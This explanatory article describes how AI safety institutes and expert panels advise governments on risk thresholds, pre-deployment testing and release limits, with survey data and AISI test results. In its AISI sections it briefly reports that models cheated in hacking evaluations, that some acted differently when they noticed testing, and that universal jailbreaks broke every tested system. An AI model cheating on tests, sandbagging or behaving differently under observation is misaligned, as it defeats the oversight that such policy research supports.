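# How AI safety institutes advise governments on thresholds, testing and deployment limits

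## Who gives the advice, and where it depends on value judgements

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests the most capable AI models and advises its government on the risks they pose. People in the field call these models frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the best available at the time. Institutes usually have no power to make a company submit a model or to block its release. But governments rely on them, and on panels of outside experts, for advice on which models need testing and which results are alarming enough to justify delaying a launch.

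Britain set up the first AI safety institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that the state should do this work because most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that some tests for national-security dangers require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

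Other countries followed. A year later, in *Our First Year*, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, counted ten equivalent bodies in an international network. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

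### Testers, reviewers and regulators

According to its founding paper, Britain's AI Security Institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions, and does not aim to designate any system as safe through its tests. Part of the reason is scientific. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's staff judge the field too young for certification, because testers cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do, and users may later find tools or techniques that make it more capable.

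An expert panel reviews evidence but runs no tests of its own. The countries at Bletchley agreed on one such review, and the British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. His drafting team summarised existing research, drawing on expertise from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The review's remit excluded policy recommendations.

A regulator can enforce legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. If a regulator with such powers finds that a model can help to plan a cyberattack, the developer may have a legal duty to respond. A minister or a company may use or ignore the same finding from an institute.

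### From a test to a decision

Before a test can lead to advice, somebody has to choose a harm, measure a capability, set a threshold and decide what happens when a model crosses it. Suppose the worry is that people with little training could use AI to attack a power grid. Testers have to choose that harm over others and trace how a model might contribute to it, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls risk modelling. Then they measure the relevant skills. AISI staff describe several tools for this: question sets that software grades automatically, exercises in which a model must find a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system, and open-ended probing by experts. They also run trials that compare people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The prompts should resemble those an inexperienced attacker would write. Because a model may do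 well in one branch of hacking and badly in another, a low score in one branch is weak evidence of its overall hacking ability.

AISI says it aims to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of voluntary practices, suggested that developers commit beforehand to specific safeguards at each threshold. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what its users do. It also suggested that developers prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

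Pre-deployment testing is testing before users get the model, for example when a developer gives AISI access to a finished system a few weeks before launch. Time is short at that stage. In AISI's pilot scheme, quick automated tests came first, and experts began slower work, which could take several weeks, only if the results were surprising or worrying. A deployment limit is any delay, restriction or ban on releasing or using a model, such as offering a new model only to vetted security researchers for three months.

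### Compute, capability and risk

One kind of threshold is based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one ten times higher. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

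A capability threshold is a level of model capability above which more safeguards or limits apply. For instance, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon cannot go on general release without stronger protections. This kind of threshold comes closer to what people fear, but it still leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society could defend itself.

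A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be no likelier than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that the chance of criminals using a model to do a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They regard risk thresholds as the most principled of these thresholds and the hardest to apply. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. So they propose that companies, or preferably regulators, first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out the capability at which a model would exceed it, and use that capability threshold from day to day.

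*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds, which establish that a harm is possible but often neglect the circumstances that make it more or less likely. This makes it hard to justify where a threshold is set and the safeguards it triggers.

Many assessments also count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it. If one would-be attacker in a hundred would succeed with a search engine and two in a hundred with the model, the marginal risk is one in a hundred. Koessler and colleagues warn against stating such increases in relative terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

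### Why measurement cannot supply the line

Even if testing were perfect and everyone agreed that a release carried a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a thousand people, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of safety rules in other fields, where the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Some of that hundred-thousandfold spread reflects differences between activities, such as moving dangerous goods by road and running a fixed plant, but some of it is plainly moral. Under the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. An authority that cared only about the expected number of deaths would require it to be ten times less likely. The extra factor of ten expresses a special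 aversion to large disasters, and no study of reactors could show that aversion to be correct or mistaken.

Because real tests are far from perfect, someone must also judge how much evidence is enough. In the classic statement of this point, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need much more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and they call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

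A little arithmetic shows what this means for a release. Let D be the cost of holding back a model that would have done no harm, and H the cost of releasing one that does harm. If the probability of harm is p, the expected cost of release is pH and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p)D. Holding back is right when pH is larger than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

p > D/(D + H).

If the badness of a needless delay, D, is set at 1, an adviser who considers a harmful release 99 times as bad should recommend holding back once the probability of harm passes 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. For an adviser who considers it nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

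| Probability of harm | Cost of holding back | Cost of release, H = 99 | Cost of release, H = 9 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.045 | Both release |
| 5% | 0.95 | 4.95 | 0.45 | H = 99 holds back, H = 9 releases |
| 20% | 0.80 | 19.8 | 1.8 | Both hold back |

At 5%, the two advisers can agree on every number in the test report and still give opposite advice. Below 1% or above 10%, their disagreement makes no practical difference. But current estimates of AI risk are so imprecise that it will often be hard to say with confidence whether a model falls below, within or above such a band.

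The calculation simplifies by treating harm as all or nothing and assuming that holding back prevents it entirely. If a rival is about to release a similar model, holding back may prevent only a third of the harm. The cautious adviser's 99 then falls to 33, and the line rises from 1% to about 3%. The line therefore depends partly on a forecast about competitors, but the adviser's original ratio is still a value judgement.

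### Whether advisers can leave the values to others

An obvious reply is that scientists should report the probability and let somebody else supply D and H. Rudner anticipated this, and argued that scientists who report a probability of 5% have already accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, so they must still decide whether the evidence is sufficient. His argument is clever but not entirely convincing, and not all later philosophers accepted it. Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin held that the people who apply the science are responsible for weighing the consequences of error.

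The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion, and that the people who receive the conclusion never see those choices. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the American environmental regulator in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and their tumour counts differed each time. In the 1990 review, seven experts could not agree and settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Classing every borderline growth as harmless raises few false alarms but tends to make dioxin look safer than it is, while classing them all as cancers protects the public better, at a possibly needless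 cost to industry. Assumptions about whether dioxin has a safe dose mattered even more. Countries that assumed it does set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

AI testers must make similar choices about how hard to try to draw out a hidden ability, whether a half-successful attack counts, and which result from a quick test should trigger a slow one. Sample size matters too. Douglas points out that the Dow study, with 50 rats at each dose, could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly argues that the useful question about a safety test is which propositions it can establish. In one of its examples, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred has about a 0.5% chance of giving none across 520 independent prompts, so a clean result is strong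 evidence against a failure rate that high. If the model fails once in a thousand prompts, the chance of a clean result is about 59%. Whether that lower failure rate matters in a product with millions of users depends on the consequences of the failures.

Scholars disagree about whether values belong inside the scientific work. MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment, in which assessors weigh evidence and estimate quantities only to describe the world accurately, and values enter openly in a structured analysis of the decision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but concludes that advisers to policymakers cannot avoid value judgements in practice, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Douglas also limits the role of values in her 2009 book *Science,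 Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that values may help to decide how much uncertainty to accept but may never replace evidence for a conclusion. The reviewer objects that if better evidence reduces the need for values, her argument seems to support keeping their role as small as possible, which is close to the ideal she rejects.

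MacGillivray's separation is attractive for AI because an institute could publish a range for the probability of harm and show how its advice would change with different values of H. But this requires a usable estimate of that probability, which usually doesn't exist for frontier models. An institute can more easily report whether a model has crossed a capability line. Whoever drew that line has already judged how much risk is tolerable and what proof is sufficient, whether or not they wrote that judgement down.

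### Five premises

A normative premise is a value judgement that advice depends on and that no test can settle. Five such premises recur whenever governments take advice on frontier AI.

1. Which harms count? AISI has concentrated on the harms with the greatest potential scale and on areas where government has special expertise, which puts chemical, biological and cyber misuse near the top. Capability tests suit such dangers. Ziosi and colleagues note that they suit others badly, among them risks to fundamental rights, which do not show up in a model's performance. Scope can also depend on a rule about causes: one example rule that Koessler and colleagues offer would count the victims of misuse and leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.

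2. How much risk is tolerable? British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under a common approach to the zone between two such limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions becomes grossly disproportionate. Any such figure depends on what the public gets in return. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefits, a method that would miss much of the value of a scientific advance made with AI.

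3. Against what baseline? The comparison may be with a world without AI, with the developer's last model or with whatever competitors already sell. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports, allows the company to consider whether another firm's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker protections, in which case a new release is less likely to add much risk. The reasoning is sound for a single release. Repeated across an industry, it invites what Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Ten models that each add one percentage point of risk all look minor beside their predecessors, and together they add ten.

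4. Who must prove what? A model may go out unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, or stay in until its developer shows that it is safe. When the evidence is weak, that default will often decide the outcome. Early drug approvals treated the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* traces the modern demand for larger, pre-registered trials to the failures that followed, thalidomide among them.

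5. Who decides? In 2023 the UK government thought companies best placed to judge which safety practices applied to them. Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators set the limits, because the harms fall largely on outsiders and companies have a motive to find their own risks acceptable. Other researchers want a say for the public, for example through panels that include several kinds of stakeholder, though whether advisers ought to follow public opinion is a dispute of its own.

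## What 166 experts said about setting thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They agreed to publish these thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain how they had chosen them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

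The companies did not define "severe", "adequately" or "intolerable". Each could express its thresholds in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. Each would also judge for itself, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", whether the risk left after safeguards was low enough.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative promised in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Their examples of dangerous abilities were helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement to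 develop shared risk thresholds. China attended the meetings but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers had agreed to decide when a risk is large enough to count as severe. In Seoul, the companies were given the separate question of whether a severe risk is tolerable, which is a value judgement.

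### What became of the promises

By November 2025, at least 12 of the companies had published or announced a safety framework, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the international review that Bengio chairs. The number of signatories had grown to 20 by then, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had published no framework, including all three Chinese ones. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation group METR, also listed Mistral AI and Inflection AI among those without one.

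The frameworks rarely give a figure for tolerable risk. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, most of them familiar from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. Some thresholds require only further approval. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the highest risk score in NVIDIA's framework requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own ethics committee.

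The thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic first postponed setting a threshold for hacking, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it still tests for the ability.

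Governments have made less progress than companies. In Paris, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together AI developers, regulators and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the participants acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, which precise numbers can hide. The meeting ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. In January 2026 there was still no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

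### Who the experts were

Between the two summits, researchers at the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford asked experts what thresholds should look like (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were researchers at universities, non-profits and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey.

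About 65% of the respondents were men. Almost a third lived in the United States, 16% in Britain and 14% in France. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of them. The respondents were a reasonable mix of people who already work on AI policy, but they weren't a random sample of any group. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative.

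The questionnaire contained 98 statements under 13 questions. Respondents rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with an option for "I don't know". These were the five statements with the highest average scores and the five with the lowest:

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
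| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof, meaning regularly updated | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
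| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed strongly that there should be a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25), but nobody asked them where it should be, and none of the 98 statements proposed a level. Their agreement is consistent with their dislike of a single risk threshold, because they wanted different limits for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

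The survey also could not show whether thresholds are a good idea, because Schuett and colleagues never asked the experts that. They concede that the questionnaire may have implied the answer.

### Compute, capability and risk

Compute thresholds divided the experts more than anything else. On average, they were close to neutral about having any (0.28). They agreed that compute should not determine on its own whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using it to select models for closer examination (0.68). Experts from business leaned slightly against that last use (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). The business group had only about 25 members, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

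Capability thresholds were more popular. The experts agreed that crossing one should lead to more safeguards (1.23) and, if adequate safeguards were impossible, to a pause in development and deployment (0.83). But they thought it unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and saw the weakness of current tests as an obstacle (1.21). Support for a pause was stronger (1.27) for red lines, which Schuett and colleagues defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

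The experts wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22). They were evenly balanced on whether current risk estimates are too unreliable for a rule that blocks any model above the limit (0.00). They worried about the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23), and even more that companies would understate risks to stay under the limit (1.44).

### Who should decide, according to the experts

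The experts most favored giving authority over thresholds to a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were neutral about having governments set outer limits and companies fill in the details (−0.03). They rated academic and research institutions highest as sources of advice (1.43), followed by civil society, intergovernmental bodies, companies and the people most affected by the risks. The general public came last, but its score was still positive (0.66).

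Some respondents said the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public whether a test of hacking skill is valid, but a much weaker reason not to ask how many deaths would be too many, because technical knowledge doesn't settle that question.

The answers on how to justify a risk threshold lean the same way. Respondents gave similar, mild support to surveys of what experts find acceptable (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They gave none to "revealed preferences", the risks that people seem to accept in daily life, for instance by driving (−0.02). There is good reason to distrust that method, since drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves. But Schuett and colleagues did not include a statement about asking the public what level of risk it would accept, so the survey does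 not show what the experts think of that option.

### The open consultation

The OECD also ran a public consultation on its website from late July to 1 October 2024. Anyone who logged in could answer its six open questions, and 45 people did. They included Yoshua Bengio, the compute researcher Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had written a well-known critique of compute thresholds. At least three participants had also taken the expert survey.

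Participants answered the consultation in their own words, so it brought in ideas that the survey had mostly left out. Fourteen wanted thresholds that depend on where a model is used and how many people it reaches, eleven mentioned the model's autonomy, and five suggested measuring the economic value that AI adds by automating research and development. Twenty-six said compute thresholds should only complement other thresholds, three thought them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them. For models that exceed a threshold, the most common proposals were continuous monitoring (15) and rules on accountability and liability (13).

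The consultation is a useful source of arguments but almost worthless as evidence of public opinion. Its organisers advertised it by email, on LinkedIn and on an OECD blog, and the first question asked which publications on AI risk thresholds people had found useful, which few members of the general public could answer. Anyone could respond, but the 45 people who did chose to take part and were not necessarily typical of those who didn't. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

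### From a tolerable risk to a capability line

Participants recommended the 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues more often than any other publication. Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide how much risk is tolerable and derive capability thresholds from that decision. Schuett is one of the paper's three authors, and another, Markus Anderljung, took the survey, so the survey is not an independent check on the paper's ideas.

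Part of their case is that estimating risk makes thresholds more consistent. A company that sets one threshold for hacking and another for biology without estimating the risk at either may accept far more danger in one field than in the other. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the mismatch. Setting the risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to justify a higher risk once it has an expensive model ready to sell. Considering likelihood can tighten a threshold, but it can also loosen one, for instance when attackers cannot get access to the model.

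Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack somewhere in the world is 1.0% a year, and would rise to 1.3% if a company released a new model. A rule allows any release to add at most 0.1 percentage points. The model would add 0.3, three times the limit, so the company must hold it back or find safeguards that remove at least two-thirds of the added risk.

To turn the rule into a capability threshold, we have to break the 1.0% into parts. Say there is a 10% chance each year that a group makes a serious attempt, and one attempt in ten succeeds:

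0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010, or 1.0%.

If the model raises the success rate to 13% and leaves the number of attempts unchanged, the yearly chance becomes 1.3%. The rule allows 1.1%, which corresponds to a success rate of 11%. The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability that raises attackers' success rate from 10% to 11%.

Almost every number here would be extremely hard to obtain. A 1.0% yearly chance means one attack a century on average, and 1.3% means one every 77 years, so nobody could use historical records to tell them apart. Researchers running an experiment would need nearly 15,000 people with the model and as many without it, all attempting some harmless substitute for the real task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 11% at the usual level of statistical significance. They would still not learn whether access to the model leads more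 groups to try. If experts could say only that the yearly chance with the model lies between 1.05% and 2%, the increase might be anywhere from half the limit to ten times the limit.

The limit of 0.1 points, by contrast, is a judgment about how much risk to accept in return for whatever good the model does, not an estimate. If an attack would kill 10,000 people on average, the limit allows ten expected deaths a year. It is also much looser if it applies to biological attacks alone than if it applies to every kind of attack combined. American regulators have used both approaches for rocket launches, first setting separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers and later replacing them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

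Two further choices involve values as well as technical judgment. The first is which baseline to measure added risk against. If a rival's model had already raised the chance of an attack to 1.25%, the new model would add only 0.05 percentage points and pass. The second is which end of an uncertain range to compare with the limit. Someone who fears a harmful release more than a needless delay will use the higher estimate, 2%.

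### Whether the estimates are good enough

The main objection to this method is that its estimates are unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues accept much of this criticism. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and general principles of safe design, but not to determine them. They also propose asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily push the overall estimate towards the result they want. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's view that capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk.

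The compromise is sensible, but the risk estimate is still uncertain. If it is wrong, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, however accurately testers measure the capability. The surveyed experts seem to have had similar doubts. They only mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56), less than half the score for using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions. Koessler and colleagues, however, consider setting capability thresholds the more important use. Respondents from business were neutral (−0.08) on a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the others were mildly in favour (0.70).

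Anterola and colleagues have since tried the method on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compared the totals with and without AI. They started from yearly worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs were their own illustrative guesses.

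In the end they proposed requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at all, which no model had done before 2026. They say this threshold would stand even if their harm estimates changed. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical minimum. Two years after Seoul, a serious attempt to start from expected harm had produced a useful capability threshold for hacking, but that threshold was based on a visible jump in ability rather than a decision about how much harm to tolerate.

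### Red and yellow lines from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, set thresholds without waiting for better estimates. In 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework has two lines for each danger. A model that crosses the red line poses an intolerable risk and should not be developed further or deployed. The yellow line is an early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the idea of the two lines, proposed only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous proof of safety for models above it.

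The laboratory applied these lines to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line. None crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation. These results from July 2025 are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Still, a state-backed body published both its lines and its verdicts, which the ministers in Seoul had hoped to make possible across borders. However, the laboratory ran the tests itself, and the experts gave their highest score to verification by outsiders.

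Concordia AI has since worked on a related framework with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, one of the three Chinese signatories that had published nothing by 2025. Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models that anyone can download, which a developer cannot take back after release.

The choice of which dangers to cover is itself a value judgement. Anterola and colleagues cover hacking, biology and automated AI research because the main frontier companies track those categories. Persuasion is not among them. In Shanghai, most models had already passed the yellow warning line for persuasion, even though people were using such models every day. This could mean that companies should have restricted the models more tightly, or that the yellow line was too low. A low yellow line requires some extra testing and safeguards from developers, whereas a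 low red line would stop useful models altogether, so it makes sense to set the yellow line more cautiously than the red one. How much more cautiously depends on how one weighs unnecessary work against missed dangers.

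## The British institute's tests and reports

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for many of the same dangers as Shanghai AI Laboratory, but its main public report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), contains no red or yellow lines. The only thresholds in the report are those that developers set for themselves. AISI measures what a model can do and mostly leaves ministers and companies to set limits.

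### How a test runs

AISI began testing models before their release around the start of 2024. Developers voluntarily give the testers remote access to a version of the model, sometimes before launch and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. AISI has focused on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

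Most of the work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and safeguards. Autonomy includes the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers or do AI research without help.

In chemistry and biology, AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience also answered them, scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In a longer type of task, the model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure. An automated judge built from AI models marks the instructions from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. To check the marks, scientists followed some of the instructions in a laboratory.

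Hacking tasks come in four grades, from technically minded novice to expert with at least ten years' experience. The model gets software tools and attempts each task alone, usually ten times, and AISI averages the results. Experts also estimate how long each task would take a person, so the testers can work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The hardest exercises use a "cyber range", a simulated computer network in which the model has to chain many steps into one attack.

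The testers check a model's safeguards by acting as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, and record how long it takes to find one.

All these results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% of the basic version's text budget to reach a 25% success rate. AISI concedes that it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't give them as much computing power as it could and often cannot retrain them for a task. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing power also changed how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. Deciding when to stop trying is one of the hidden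 choices that Douglas warned about.

Tests can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Models might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly. An automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

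The findings go to AI companies, national-security agencies and other governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). They can also reach the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, who is both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as Computer Weekly noted. The public sees only some of the findings. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained.

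### Two years of results, and what has changed since

These were some of the main figures in the Trends Report:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks of an hour or more completed | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
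| Score on biology questions, relative to experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards on biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The experts scored 38% in biology, and the best model's score was 60% higher, or about 61%. On another set of questions, about fixing experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, scoring a little over 80%.

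The self-replication figure comes from simplified tasks. The models were much better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones, such as keeping a copy running. AISI thought they were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

The safeguards figure offers limited reassurance, because AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and basic methods that anyone could look up broke some recent systems. More capable models were barely harder to break, with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences. In February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may no longer be a good measure of protection.

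Other figures are also out of date. The Trends Report estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months, and treated that as the slowest likely rate. In May 2026 AISI found that it was doubling every few months and that the pace was increasing. In 2025 models struggled with the early stages of a cyber range, but by early May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. In hacking, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models by six to ten months for most of 2025, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed to four to seven months.

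Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. A government that reviewed its thresholds once a year could therefore find that models had passed several of them since the last review.

### Measuring without recommending

AISI says its report is meant to provide "accessible, data-driven insights" and warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. The report has no list of policy recommendations. It comes closest to giving advice in its conclusion, which calls for three things few people in the field would oppose: safeguards that keep pace with capabilities, independent testing, and cooperation between government, industry and universities.

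The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose secretariat sits inside AISI, takes the same approach and endorses no policy. It describes a dilemma in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. Any decision about a release has to weigh these two errors.

This restraint makes sense because a company is more likely to give an unreleased model to a scientific body than to one that might campaign against its launch, and because politicians who disagree about regulation can still use the same measurements. This approach is also close to the value-neutral assessment that MacGillivray defends.

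But the restraint is only partial. AISI says on its website that it works with others "to shape global policymaking", and the UK government expects the Trends Report to inform policy and AISI's findings to help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Somebody must decide whether a 50% success rate on apprentice-level hacking is tolerable. An MP without a technical background can't tell from the figure alone, and can't compare it with a threshold if no minister has set one.

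A committee of MPs made much the same complaint in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and the first was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, and scientists should inform those decisions. That division seems right, but so far AISI has provided the scientific advice without the government deciding which risks are acceptable.

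AISI has since moved closer to giving advice. In October 2026 it published a paper on good practice for developers, in which it stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It followed this with a letter in November.

### The judgements inside the measurements

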